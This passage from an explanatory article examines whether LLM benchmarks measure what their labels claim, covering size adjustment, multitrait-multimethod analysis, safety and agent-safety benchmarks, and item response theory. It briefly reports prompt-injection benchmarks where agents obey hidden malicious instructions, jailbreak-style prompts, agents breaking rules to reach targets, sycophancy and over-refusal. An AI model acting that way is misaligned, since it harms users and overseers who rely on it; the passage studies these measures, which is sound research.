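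The base model may be a better variable to adjust for than size. Modified versions of one base model, which are common on leaderboards, usually share a parameter count and much of their training data. *Discovering Hierarchical Latent Capabilities of Language Models via Causal Representation Learning* controls for the base model as a common cause, then looks for relations among abilities. This removes everything that versions of a base model inherit from it, including its size, and leaves mostly the effects of later training.

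### Does adjusting for size remove real ability?

Among schoolchildren, reading and arithmetic scores both rise with age. If a researcher adjusts for age, the correlation between the two scores will fall. The adjusted correlation shows whether children who are ahead of their age group in reading are also ahead in arithmetic. The drop does not mean that older children only appear to read better.

Similarly, adding parameters may make an LLM better at reasoning, which may then raise its scores on many benchmarks. If so, adjusting for size also removes some of the ability. Kearns's factor model treats size as a cause of the abilities, which fits poorly with calling the general factor an illusion because it correlates with size. Zhu is more careful in adjusting for release date and does not treat it as noise, because newer LLMs benefit from real improvements in data, algorithms and training.

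Adjusting for model size or release date would correct the scores, rather than discard information about ability, if size or date raised scores without raising the ability the benchmark is named after. This could happen if LLMs were trained on the test task. Larger LLMs might also remember more of their training text, including discussions of benchmark questions. The scores alone cannot show how much of the effect of size is unrelated to that ability.

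The adjustment also cannot distinguish Epoch AI's "deep" world, with one general ability, from its "contingent" world, with many separate skills. In both worlds, if size is the only common influence, the benchmarks will be correlated before the adjustment and uncorrelated after it. The correlation of 0.48 that remained in Kearns's data is also consistent with both worlds, because better training data could raise either one general ability or many separate skills.

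Whether to adjust scores for model size and release date depends on the purpose. Someone who wants to know why LLMs improved between 2023 and 2026 should not adjust, because size and date are part of the answer. For a buyer choosing between LLMs released in the same month, Zhu recommends comparing within a release window, which holds the trend over time fixed. Adjusted scores are also better for testing whether names such as "reasoning" and "knowledge" describe separate abilities, since growth in both can hide the differences between them. If they do, two reasoning benchmarks should still agree with each other more than either agrees with a knowledge benchmark among LLMs of similar size and age.

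## Do benchmarks with the same label agree with one another?

Two tests can correlate because they measure similar things or because they use similar methods. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, gave psychologists a way to distinguish these causes. A researcher measures several constructs, each by several methods, and compares all the correlations. If the tests are labeled accurately, tests of the same construct should correlate across methods, and more strongly than tests of different constructs that share a method.

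### The multitrait-multimethod matrix

Suppose a researcher tests LLMs on reasoning and knowledge, and uses two formats for each: multiple-choice questions, and written answers that another LLM grades. The four tests might correlate as follows (the numbers are invented):

| | Reasoning, multiple choice | Reasoning, written | Knowledge, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning, written | 0.70 | | |
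| Knowledge, multiple choice | 0.45 | 0.30 | |
| Knowledge, written | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.70 |

The table contains three kinds of evidence:

- Convergent validity: the two reasoning tests correlate at 0.70 despite their different formats, and so do the two knowledge tests.
- Discriminant validity: a reasoning test and a knowledge test correlate less than that, at 0.45 or 0.30.
- A method effect: a reasoning test and a knowledge test correlate at 0.45 if they share a format, but only at 0.30 if they don't.

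Kearns illustrates convergent validity with two mathematics benchmarks. If MATH and FrontierMath both measure mathematical skill, an LLM that is above average on one should be above average on the other.

If the 0.70s and the 0.45s in the table were swapped, the multiple-choice reasoning test would agree better with the multiple-choice knowledge test than with the written reasoning test, and a factor analysis would probably find a multiple-choice factor and a written-answer factor. The constructs would still have some effect, because 0.45 is higher than 0.30, but the format would matter more. Campbell and Fiske thought this was usual in research on differences between people. In a 1934 study of schoolchildren, classmates' ratings of courtesy and honesty correlated at 0.74, but their courtesy ratings correlated at only 0.13 with a word-association test of courtesy.

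A test can also fail because it correlates too strongly with tests of other constructs. In the 1930s, the psychologist Robert Thorndike examined a test of "social intelligence". Three of its parts correlated with one another at 0.23 to 0.31, but each correlated at 0.31 to 0.48 with the part of a general mental test that used a similar kind of task. The results gave no reason to treat social intelligence as a separate ability. Campbell and Fiske argued that, because "one cannot define without implying distinctions", researchers who propose a construct must always make such comparisons.

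Whether an ability is part of the method or the construct depends on what the tester wants to measure. For example, the ability to follow instructions about how to write an answer is a nuisance in a mathematics benchmark but the construct in an instruction-following benchmark.

### How Desai and colleagues labelled 56 benchmarks

Nobody designed the public benchmarks as a set, so they don't cover every combination of construct and format. Desai and colleagues adapted Campbell and Fiske's approach to the existing benchmarks. They ran 53 instruction-tuned LLMs from 31 families on 56 benchmarks, using up to 1,000 questions from each.

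They first took a short phrase from each benchmark's original paper describing what the benchmark was meant to measure. If HELM, the Stanford suite, had already categorised the benchmark, they used that category as the label. They grouped the other benchmarks by how similar their phrases were. For example, one paper mentioned "safety discrimination capabilities" and another called its benchmark a "content safety dataset", so both received the label "safety detection". This produced four capability labels (reasoning, knowledge, comprehension and summarisation) and seven safety labels (refusal, over-refusal, safety detection, ethics, privacy, unsafe behaviour and bias).

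Some of these groups combine dissimilar tasks. "Unsafe behaviour" includes both WMDP, which is a multiple-choice exam on knowledge useful for making weapons, and a test of whether a model repeats the user's opinions. "Reasoning" includes competition mathematics and a task in which the model decides whether two database records describe the same thing. TruthfulQA counts as a knowledge benchmark here, although it loaded on the reasoning factor in Burnell and colleagues' analysis. Disagreement between benchmarks with the same label may therefore be partly due to the labelling.

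Desai and colleagues then dropped eight benchmarks. On four of them, the best model scored too close to the median model for the ranking to mean much. On the other four, three models ranked in a different order than on HELM because of the answer format. On bAbI, for example, the instructions required a one-word answer, but 52 of the 1,000 questions needed two words, such as "west north". Forty-seven models scored zero on all 52. The comparison with HELM covered only three models, so similar faults may remain in the other 48 benchmarks.

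### Capability benchmarks agree across labels

Desai and colleagues found that, apart from summarisation, benchmarks with the same capability label ranked models no more similarly than benchmarks with different labels. The average correlation was the same for both groups to two decimal places, and the result was almost identical for models from before October 2024 and for newer ones.

Summarisation was the only capability label that separated from the rest, but this may be a method effect. Only two benchmarks had that label, and both are scored by counting the pairs of adjacent words that a summary shares with a reference summary, a rule that no other benchmark in the set uses.

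Desai and colleagues also compared the benchmarks question by question, using the 37 benchmarks whose answers are simply right or wrong. They used a simple model from item response theory, a branch of test theory that relates each answer to the test-taker's ability and the question's difficulty:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

Here θ is the LLM's ability and b is the question's difficulty. An LLM whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50 per cent chance of answering correctly. For each pair of benchmarks, the test had four steps:

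1. Hide 20 per cent of the answers.
2. Fit the equation to the rest, giving each LLM one ability that applies to both benchmarks.
3. Fit it again, giving each LLM a separate ability for each benchmark.
4. Compare how well the two versions predict the hidden answers.

The AUC measured how well each method predicted which answers were correct. It is the probability that a method rates a randomly chosen correct answer as more likely to be correct than a randomly chosen wrong one, so it is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect prediction. If the benchmarks measure the same ability, modelling separate abilities should barely raise the AUC.

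| Pair of benchmarks | Average gain in AUC from separate abilities |
|---|---|
| Two knowledge benchmarks | 0.002 |
| One reasoning and one knowledge benchmark | 0.011 |
| Two reasoning benchmarks | 0.016 |
| Two capability benchmarks with the same label | 0.012 |
| Two safety benchmarks with the same label | 0.032 |

Using separate abilities instead of one to describe a pair of benchmarks helps less when the pair is a reasoning benchmark and a knowledge benchmark than when both are reasoning benchmarks. A shared "reasoning" label therefore gives no reason to expect that one ability will describe two benchmarks better than it would describe a mixed pair.

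The published confidence intervals around these gains are very narrow, but they come from resampling the questions, so they don't show how much the gains would change with other LLMs. The equation also assumes that every question is equally sensitive to ability, so two benchmarks that measure the same ability with different sensitivity could seem to need separate abilities. The rankings and the question-level results sometimes conflict. The bias benchmark CALM and the record-matching task rank models fairly similarly (correlation 0.57), yet using separate abilities raises the AUC by 0.063 for that pair, about five times the average for capability benchmarks with the same label.

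Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.79 within categories and 0.68 between them, which suggests that labels carry some information. One paragraph on its page gives the two medians in the opposite order, apparently by mistake. The evidence is limited, because Epoch AI sorted its benchmarks by hand into mathematics, coding, reasoning and "other", and required only five models in common for each pair. With five models, two unrelated benchmarks would reach a rank correlation of 0.7 or more about one time in nine. Mathematics and coding are narrower categories than knowledge or comprehension, which could explain why Epoch AI found a gap and Desai and colleagues did not.

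### Safety benchmarks disagree within labels

In Desai and colleagues' data, safety benchmarks with the same label agreed much less than capability benchmarks with the same label, with an average correlation 0.29 lower. The difference was larger among newer models (0.38) than among older ones (0.21), so weak early models did not cause it. For refusal, safety detection and bias, many correlations between benchmarks with the same label were close to zero or negative.

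There was little reason to expect agreement in some groups. One of the two privacy benchmarks compares a model's ratings of how sensitive information is with people's ratings. The other checks whether the model gives away email addresses. A model could closely match people's ratings and still leak an address it memorized from its training data.

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, had already found that the word "safety" covered very different kinds of test. They gave each of 26 chat models a general capability score, the first principal component of 12 capability benchmarks, and correlated it with scores on safety benchmarks. In this table, a positive correlation means that more capable models seem safer:

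| Area | Benchmark | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Ethics | ETHICS: recognising everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| Ethics | MACHIAVELLI: harmful behaviour in text adventures | −0.50 |
| Ethics | Sycophancy: repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA: avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| Bias | BBQ, questions with enough information to answer | 0.77 |
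| Bias | BBQ, ambiguous questions | −0.37 |

For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.68 with one another. ETHICS and TruthfulQA therefore correlated with general capability at least as strongly as many capability benchmarks did. Ren and colleagues warn that benchmarks like these make it easy to present improvements in capability as progress on safety, a practice they call "safetywashing".

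They suggest that the three ethics results may differ because ETHICS tests whether a model can identify what is right, while the other two test how it tends to behave. They also caution against relying on this distinction without checking it empirically, since a test of behaviour might depend on capability too. The choice of formula can also matter. On the same MMLU questions, one common measure of whether a model's confidence is justified correlated with its accuracy at 0.955, and another at only 0.20.

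A benchmark that correlates highly with capability may still measure safety, since more capable models may really repeat fewer common misconceptions. But a developer cannot use a rising TruthfulQA score to show that a model has become more truthful than expected from its general progress.

Desai and colleagues found a weaker version of this pattern. Benchmarks of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated slightly more with capability benchmarks than with benchmarks under other safety labels. The average difference was only 0.04, ignoring the signs of the correlations. Privacy and unsafe behaviour had strongly negative correlations with capability. A negative correlation is expected for WMDP, because a correct answer shows dangerous knowledge and counts as unsafe. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 666 of the 1,000 WMDP questions, and each refusal counted as a wrong answer. A model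 could therefore get the same safe-looking score through ignorance or caution.

### Refusal and over-refusal

Refusal and over-refusal were the most clearly separated labels. Refusal benchmarks test whether a model declines harmful requests, while over-refusal benchmarks test whether it answers harmless requests that look harmful, such as how to kill a computer process. Scores on the two kinds of benchmark had an average correlation of −0.42, where a higher score is better on both. The average correlation was −0.48 when another LLM regraded four of the datasets.

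In the question-level test, modeling separate abilities raised the AUC by 0.062 for a refusal benchmark paired with an over-refusal benchmark, compared with 0.021 for two refusal benchmarks and 0.010 for two over-refusal benchmarks. Desai and colleagues interpret this as the labels working as intended, because researchers created over-refusal benchmarks to catch a failure that refusal benchmarks miss.

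But a single tendency could produce much the same result. A model that refuses nearly everything will do very well on refusal and very badly on over-refusal, and a model that refuses nothing will do the opposite. The question-level test can't detect this, because it assumes that a single shared ability helps on both benchmarks. Desai and colleagues reversed the privacy and unsafe behaviour scores to avoid this problem when comparing them with capability benchmarks, but they don't describe reversing the over-refusal scores. The large gain therefore doesn't show that refusal and over-refusal are separate traits.

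The correlation of −0.42 is far from −1, so a general readiness to refuse probably doesn't fully explain the scores. Some models may be better than others at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, and random error also weakens the correlation. A company choosing a model needs both scores, because a model can do well on one by refusing too much and on the other by refusing too little.

### Agreement that comes from the format

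Bias benchmarks come closest to Campbell and Fiske's design, because several of them score gender bias and racial bias separately. If gender bias is one construct, gender scores from two benchmarks should correlate more strongly than a gender score and a race score from the same benchmark. Desai and colleagues found the opposite. Correlations between scores for different groups on the same benchmark were, on average, 0.72 higher than correlations between scores for the same group on different benchmarks.

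This gap may partly reflect different definitions of bias, not just different test formats. BBQ tests whether a model falls back on stereotypes when a story doesn't give enough information. The fairness test in DecodingTrust, a suite of trustworthiness tests, measures whether a model's predictions about people's incomes differ by race and gender. A model could do well on one and badly on the other without any inconsistency. Because the benchmarks differ in both how they define bias and how they test for it, these correlations can't show how much each difference contributes to the gap.

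Desai and colleagues also estimated the effects of label and format together. They took all the benchmarks labelled reasoning, comprehension or refusal and recorded, for each pair, whether the two shared a label and whether they shared a format. They then used a regression to predict the correlation between the two benchmarks from these facts. With three formats, both effects were clear, but the effect of format was twice as large. When they counted only whether an LLM graded the answers, the effect of the label disappeared:

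| Formats distinguished | Effect of a shared format | Effect of a shared label |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice, written answers with exact matching, and written answers that an LLM grades | 0.275 | 0.138 |
| Answers that an LLM grades, and all others | 0.526 | −0.058 |

The second row is less convincing than it looks, because format and label almost coincide in these data. An LLM graded nine of the ten refusal benchmarks and none of the reasoning or comprehension benchmarks. Nearly the same benchmarks would therefore group together whether the cause was a shared refusal construct or a shared grading method.

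Only one refusal benchmark, the multiple-choice part of SG-Bench, used another format. Its rankings were more like those of other multiple-choice benchmarks than those of the other refusal benchmarks. A method effect would produce this pattern, but this is a single case. Choosing the safer of two options may also be a different skill from declining a request, in which case the multiple-choice part differs from the rest in construct as well as format.

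Regrading four of the datasets with a different LLM barely changed the result, so it doesn't depend on the quirks of one grader. It could still depend on a tendency LLM graders share, such as treating cautiously written answers as refusals.

### Does a bias benchmark measure reasoning?

Burnell and colleagues found that BBQ, a bias benchmark, loaded on a reasoning factor, so Desai and colleagues tested whether it is mislabelled. They took BBQ's average correlation with the reasoning benchmarks and subtracted its average correlation with the other bias benchmarks, ignoring the signs of the correlations. A positive difference would mean that BBQ's rankings of models look more like those of the reasoning benchmarks than those of the other bias benchmarks. For BBQ's accuracy score, the difference was 0.15 (95 per cent interval 0.07 to 0.23).

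BBQ's questions suggest why. In one of them, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model must say which of them is strong. The correct answer is that the story doesn't give enough information to tell. A model might answer "John" because it has learned a stereotype or because its reading comprehension is poor, and both mistakes lower the accuracy score equally. BBQ has a separate bias score, but companies report accuracy more often. BBQ was the only bias benchmark in OpenAI's report on GPT-5 and Anthropic's report on Claude Sonnet 4.6.

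DecodingTrust's fairness test had a similar problem. Models that ranked higher on knowledge benchmarks tended to rank lower on this test, and that correlation was stronger, by 0.14, than the test's correlation with bias benchmarks. A model that knows more about actual inequality may predict more unequal incomes and so get a worse fairness score. As a check, Desai and colleagues applied the procedure to OR-Bench, an over-refusal benchmark. OR-Bench matched its own label better than any capability label they tried, by at least 0.52.

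These results are good evidence that general capability affects BBQ accuracy, but weaker evidence that BBQ measures reasoning in particular. Reasoning and knowledge benchmarks rank models similarly, so BBQ might correlate almost as strongly with knowledge benchmarks. Bias benchmarks also hardly agree with one another, so a bias benchmark that depends even moderately on capability may correlate better with capability benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks.

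### Agent-safety benchmarks

Safety benchmarks disagree even more for agents, which are LLMs that carry out tasks with tools such as email or a web browser. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 models on four such benchmarks. AgentHarm tests whether an agent will carry out harmful requests. AgentDojo and InjecAgent test whether it obeys malicious instructions hidden in the material it reads, an attack called prompt injection. ODCV-Bench tests whether it breaks rules to reach a target.

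The researchers measured overall agreement with Kendall's W, which is 1 when all rankings are identical and averages 0.25 for four random rankings. They got 0.10. This means the average correlation between two of the rankings was about −0.2, so some of them tended to put the models in opposite orders. For example, Grok 4.20 was the least safe model on AgentHarm and ODCV-Bench but the safest on AgentDojo. With so few models, though, agreement this low is consistent with chance.

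AgentDojo and InjecAgent are the two benchmarks with the same label, but their results are weak evidence about whether the label is sound. Ten of the 12 models resisted every InjecAgent attack, even in its harder setting, so their scores can't be used to rank them. AgentDojo's attacks were much harder to resist, and they succeeded every time against GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

Model rankings were consistent across four sets of tasks in AgentDojo, such as banking and travel, with correlations of 0.76 to 0.92. Campbell and Fiske would have called this reliability, which is agreement between similar methods, and would have looked for agreement between different methods as evidence of validity.

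*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, July 2026) is a later, larger audit that used AgentHarm, InjecAgent, AgentDojo and R-Judge. Eighteen models had results on every benchmark except AgentDojo, and the median correlation between benchmarks was only 0.22. Llama 3.1 8B was the safest of the 18 on AgentHarm. But on R-Judge, where a model reads records of an agent's actions and decides whether they are unsafe, it correctly recognised only 4 per cent of the harmless records. AgentHarm may overstate the safety of weak models, because it counts a harmful task as safe if the agent tried to complete it and failed.

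Across the first seven models, the ability to recognise harmless records had a correlation of −0.64 with safety on AgentHarm, which looked like a trade-off. Across all 18 models, the correlation was 0.02. Wang and colleagues then drew random groups of seven from the 18 and found a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative, in a quarter of the groups. Li and colleagues' sample of 12 models could also produce a large correlation by chance.

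Some of the disagreement depends on the scoring rule. R-Judge's official score, F1, combines the share of unsafe records that a model catches with the share of its warnings that are correct. Because 52.7 per cent of the records are unsafe, a model that always answers "unsafe" has an F1 of 2 × 0.527 / 1.527 = 0.69. Five of the 21 models with valid R-Judge results scored lower than that, although they distinguished between safe and unsafe records to some degree. F1 had a correlation of 0.76 with MMLU, while the share of safe records that a model recognised had a correlation of only 0.16. The same answers could therefore suggest opposite conclusions about whether R-Judge measures capability, depending on how they are scored.

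The audit also contains a good example of convergence. After adjusting for scores on MMLU and GPQA, AgentHarm had a correlation of 0.72 with StrongREJECT, which tests whether models comply with forbidden requests in prompts designed to get past their safeguards. Both tests measure compliance with harmful requests, but AgentHarm involves multi-step tasks with tools, while StrongREJECT involves written replies. The interval is wide, from 0.17 to 0.97, and part of the agreement could be a method effect because both tests use OpenAI models as graders. Still, this result is closer to the 0.70 in the invented table than any other in the agent safety research described here.

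Wang and colleagues object to using a score from any one of the four benchmarks as a measure of an agent's safety in general. They didn't expect the benchmarks to agree, because they target different behaviours, and they don't think the disagreement makes any of them invalid.

### Why the correlations do not reveal their causes

Desai and colleagues decline to say why the labels don't match the rankings. A safety construct may have several parts, so they don't interpret the low correlations among safety benchmarks as a sign of poor construction. They compare such a construct with the Apgar score, which doctors use to assess newborns. The score is a formative measure, meaning that it adds up five signs, such as heart rate and muscle tone, that don't have to correlate for the total to be useful.

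The two privacy benchmarks could likewise disagree because each measures a different part of privacy, or because at least one is a poor test. The disagreement alone doesn't show that the construct is vaguely defined, but it is vague in one respect, because the designers didn't say which parts of privacy it includes. Floor effects like InjecAgent's, small samples and the way the researchers grouped the benchmarks can also lower the correlations.

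The agreement across capability labels is just as ambiguous. One possibility is a general ability that helps with both reasoning and knowledge. Another is a shared format, since many of these benchmarks use multiple-choice questions. A third is the wide range of models. Suppose that, among LLMs of similar quality, two reasoning benchmarks correlate at 0.50, while a reasoning benchmark and a knowledge benchmark correlate at 0.20. If the researcher adds much weaker and much stronger LLMs until overall quality accounts for 80 per cent of the variance in every benchmark, the correlations become:

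- two reasoning benchmarks: 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.50 = 0.90
- one reasoning and one knowledge benchmark: 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.84

The gap has shrunk from 0.30 to 0.06, although the two abilities are as distinct as before. Desai and colleagues did not adjust for size or general ability, and their open models ranged from 0.5 billion to 685 billion parameters. A real difference between reasoning and knowledge could easily be too small to see in such a sample. Epoch AI warns of the same problem in its own figures. One of its benchmarks covers models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), and models that far apart will rank the same way on almost any test.

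Desai and colleagues suggest that future studies remove the first principal component before comparing labels. This would make smaller differences easier to see, but it would also lower the remaining correlations, as it did in Krakauer's analysis. Only the difference between same-label and different-label pairs would then be informative, not the sign of any one correlation.

The opacity of LLMs could also explain the capability results. If LLMs learn facts and methods of reasoning from the same texts in the same way, the distinction between knowledge and reasoning may not describe them well. But many benchmarks mix the two. MedQA, which is labeled "knowledge", uses questions from medical licensing exams, and many of these require a diagnosis as well as remembered facts. Two such benchmarks could rank LLMs alike even if knowledge and reasoning were quite separate inside the models. A total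 score doesn't show this mixture, because a question that needs only a remembered fact counts as much as one that needs several steps of inference.

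## What the individual questions inside a benchmark show

Two LLMs can get the same score on a benchmark by answering different questions correctly. Answers to individual questions contain evidence that the total score omits, including evidence about whether the questions measure the same thing.

### Difficulty and discrimination

The version of item response theory that Desai and colleagues used describes each question only by its difficulty. The two-parameter version adds a discrimination, which measures how sharply the question separates strong test-takers from weak ones:

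P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

θ and b are again the LLM's ability and the question's difficulty, and a is the discrimination. Suppose two questions both have a difficulty of 1, but the first has a discrimination of 2 and the second 0.5. On the first question, an LLM with an ability of 0 has a 12 per cent chance of answering correctly, and one with an ability of 2 has an 88 per cent chance. On the second, the chances are 38 and 62 per cent. The second question is just as hard on average, but answers to it are much weaker evidence of which LLM is better.

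The formula also works for safety tests if a safe response counts as correct. In *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026), a difficult question is one on which even relatively safe models tend to respond unsafely. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues fitted the formula to eight safety benchmarks in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) and found that discrimination varied roughly tenfold within each. Desai and colleagues' assumption that all questions discriminate equally is therefore a poor one, at least for safety.

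Reliable estimates of discrimination need many test-takers, and there are far fewer LLMs than questions. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues split their models in half and picked the 25 questions with the highest discrimination in the first half. In the second half, these questions kept only 28 per cent of their discrimination on one benchmark and 38 per cent on another. A method that pulls extreme estimates towards typical values raised these figures to 68 and 76 per cent.

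A simpler measure of discrimination is the correlation between a question and the total score on all the others. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) applies it to 66 models on MMLU. One question had a correlation of 0.84, but others had correlations near zero or below, so some models that did well on the rest of the benchmark did worse on those questions. Such a question might have a wrong answer key, have ambiguous wording, or test something different. MMLU-Pro had fewer of these questions, as its designers intended, but some remained even after expert review.

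### Questions that stay correlated

Item response theory usually assumes local independence. Among LLMs of equal ability, getting one question right should not make an LLM more likely to get another right:

P(both correct | θ) = P(first correct | θ) × P(second correct | θ)

Questions show local dependence when they stay correlated after the analyst has accounted for the ability they are meant to measure, which violates the assumption of local independence. For example, two questions about the same passage can be locally dependent because an LLM that misreads the passage may get both wrong.

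Hardy and colleagues show how a hidden trait can produce local dependence. If two questions have loadings of 0.6 and 0.5 on the intended ability, that ability produces a correlation of 0.30 between them. If they also have loadings of 0.5 and 0.4 on an unrelated tendency to follow the required answer format, the correlation rises by 0.20 to 0.50. An analyst who accounts only for the ability will find 0.20 left over. Memorised text or a narrower ability that both questions need could produce the same leftover correlation, so its size does not identify the cause.

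Sometimes the cause is easy to find. The item-level data paper examines a task from bAbI that is supposed to test basic deduction. A typical question explains that wolves are afraid of mice and that Emily is a wolf, then asks what Emily is afraid of. All of the roughly 1,000 questions have this form, so the correct animal should make no difference to an LLM that can do the deduction. Yet when the researchers grouped the questions by their loadings on three factors, the groups followed the answers almost perfectly:

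| Correct answer | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse | 225 | 0 | 0 |
| Cat | 221 | 3 | 0 |
| Wolf | 6 | 326 | 0 |
| Sheep | 0 | 0 | 240 |

An LLM that can't do the deduction reliably might favour "wolf" because people are often afraid of wolves. It would then get many of the questions whose answer is "wolf" right and many of the others wrong. The factors reflect only differences between LLMs, so an LLM that answered everything correctly would not have helped to create these groups. The result therefore doesn't show that LLMs in general can't do the task.

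We can explain the bAbI groups without appealing to opaque models or vaguely defined constructs. Basic deduction is a fairly clear construct, and a preference for certain answers is easy to understand, although nobody could have found that preference from the total scores.

### What a name from GPT-5 is worth

*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* also describes four factors in MMLU-Pro. Questions from the same subject, such as physics or psychology, often had quite different loadings. To interpret each factor, the researchers gave OpenAI's GPT-5 the 100 questions with the largest loadings, ignoring whether the loadings were positive or negative, and then revised its suggestions by hand:

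| Factor | Name | Example of a question |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Formal, quantitative, multi-step modelling | Calculating the voltage a transformer needs |
| 2 | Domain-specific recall and simple reasoning | The Federal Reserve's instruments of control |
| 3 | Conceptual understanding and explanation | The meaning of "hypothesis testing" |
| 4 | Applied synthesis and case-based judgement | Why demand might fall when a price falls |

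A language model can find a theme in almost any list of questions, so these names could be wrong even though they sound reasonable. For example, if GPT-5 had received only the 240 "sheep" questions from bAbI, it might well have named them "basic deduction", because their text appears to test that. The naming also ignores the signs of the loadings. If a factor has both large positive and large negative loadings, the list mixes questions from opposite ends of the factor, and one name has to cover both.

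A factor's name would be more useful if a second person or model could read only the name and predict which questions in a new set load on the factor. The researchers could also ask GPT-5 to name random sets of 100 questions. If those names sounded just as convincing, we would learn little about the factors from the original names.

The researchers made one outside check. They expected scores on the first factor's questions to correlate with both GPQA and Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad mathematics problems, and scores on the fourth factor's questions to correlate more with GPQA. The results broadly agreed, and the second and third factors had weaker correlations with both benchmarks. This gives some support to the first factor's name, but almost any set of calculation problems should correlate with a mathematics test. Easy questions may partly explain the weaker correlations, because many MMLU-Pro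 questions no longer challenge recent models, and questions that nearly every model gets right can't correlate strongly with anything. The paper calls the GPT-assisted interpretations exploratory.

### Three factors in safety benchmarks

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used item response theory to give each model an ability score on each of their eight safety benchmarks, then ran a factor analysis on those scores. The factor analysis included 134 of their 192 models. One factor explained 47 per cent of the variance, two explained 69 per cent and three explained 77 per cent. They kept three:

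| Factor | Benchmarks | Scoring method |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and AHB (harmful requests); OR-Bench-Hard (harmless requests) at the opposite end | LLM judges |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA; Do-Not-Answer (harmful requests) | A text-similarity model; a classifier |
| Contextual harm | AdvBench (harmful requests); Health-ORSC (health-related requests) | Matching set phrases |

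The first factor is easy to understand. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench correlated at 0.89 with each other and between −0.67 and −0.77 with OR-Bench-Hard, which fits the general readiness to refuse. Desai and colleagues' question-level test could not detect this readiness, but a factor analysis can because it allows negative loadings.

The names of the other two factors fit less well. Do-Not-Answer tests whether models refuse harmful requests, so "truthfulness" describes only half of the second factor. AdvBench also tests refusal, yet it fell under a different factor from HarmBench. The three factors match three kinds of scoring: LLM judges for the first, other trained models for the second and phrase matching for the third. The third factor could therefore be a method effect. For example, if a model refuses in words that are not on the list of refusal phrases, phrase matching will count its refusals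 as unsafe answers on both AdvBench and Health-ORSC.

The number of factors is uncertain too. Parallel analysis supported three factors in one version and two in another. When Fonseca Rivera and colleagues fitted all the individual answers at once, two dimensions scored best on one criterion, but predictions for held-out models kept improving, by less each time, up to four dimensions. They consider at least two dimensions well supported and describe the names as summaries of the loadings, "not necessarily validated constructs".

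### Do questions belong to their benchmarks?

Hardy and colleagues tested the assumption that the questions in each benchmark draw on a common ability specific to that benchmark. They used the answers of 4,287 LLMs to about 20,700 questions from the six benchmarks on the newer version of Hugging Face's leaderboard. This was too much data to analyse at once, so they drew 400 small samples of questions and fitted six candidate structures to each. As a control, they shuffled the labels that assigned questions to benchmarks and fitted the structures again.

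In the table, a higher CFI means a closer fit to the correlations between questions, and a higher AUC means better predictions of held-out answers.

| Structure | CFI, true labels | CFI, shuffled labels | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| A separate, unrelated factor for each benchmark | 0.34 | 0.11 | 0.90 |
| One general factor | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.87 |
| A general factor that acts through benchmark factors | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.89 |
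| Correlated benchmark factors | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.55 |
| A general factor plus unrelated benchmark factors (bifactor) | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| A general factor plus correlated benchmark factors | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.58 |

The benchmark labels matter surprisingly little. Adding benchmark factors to the general factor in the bifactor model raises the CFI by about 0.08 with the true labels and 0.04 with random ones, so nearly half of the improvement comes from the model's extra flexibility. The most flexible structure fits better with shuffled labels than the bifactor model does with the true ones, but it predicts new answers poorly.

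Hardy and colleagues preferred the bifactor model because it fitted fairly well and predicted held-out answers best. But a model with unrelated factors predicted them almost as well, even though it gets the correlations between benchmarks badly wrong. Hardy and colleagues also warn that in human data bifactor models tend to exaggerate the general factor and absorb local dependence, and nobody knows whether these models do the same with LLM data.

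Every structure left correlations between some pairs of questions unexplained. None reached the usual CFI standard of 0.95, although Hardy and colleagues argue that researchers developed such standards for much smaller studies. Some of what the questions share evidently extends across benchmarks, and it could be a real ability that no benchmark is named after, or a shared format.

### Where differences in rank come from

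In a separate analysis of the benchmark scores, Hardy and colleagues estimated how much of the variance came from the benchmark, the model's architecture, its contributor and its deployment type. The contributor is mainly the account that uploaded the model. The deployment type covers choices such as chat training and merging models. Adding up their estimates gives four parts:

- 43 per cent comes from the benchmarks themselves, because some are harder than others. This affects all models alike and does not change their ranking.
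- 27 per cent comes from differences between kinds of model that hold across benchmarks. Contributors account for 9 points of this on their own, architecture for 4 and deployment type for 2, and combinations of the three account for the rest.
- 15 per cent comes from kinds of model doing better on some benchmarks than on others.
- 15 per cent is left over.

Who contributed a model matters more than its architecture, whether the researchers used broader or narrower categories. They do not treat the contributor effect as random noise, because people who upload models differ in their training data, computing budgets and tuning methods. But the effect complicates the opacity explanation, because a factor found on this leaderboard may reflect the habits of certain contributors rather than how LLMs work in general.

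Hardy and colleagues also ranked the models by the general factor after accounting for size, contributor and deployment type. This ranking correlated at 0.86 with the leaderboard's, and around 90 per cent of the models in the leaderboard's top tenth stayed in the top tenth. But only one of the roughly 43 models in the leaderboard's top 1 per cent stayed in the top 1 per cent. They conclude that the highest positions are very sensitive to noise. Some of the change is not noise, however, because the general factor is designed to leave out specific strengths. A model that reached the top by being unusually good at following instructions would fall even if that skill were real.

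### How noise hides agreement

Random error lowers the correlation between two tests, so benchmarks can seem to disagree when they measure similar things. The reliability of a test is the share of the variance in its scores that is not random error. Psychologists estimate what the correlation would be without the error by dividing by the square root of the product of the reliabilities:

corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability₁ × reliability₂)

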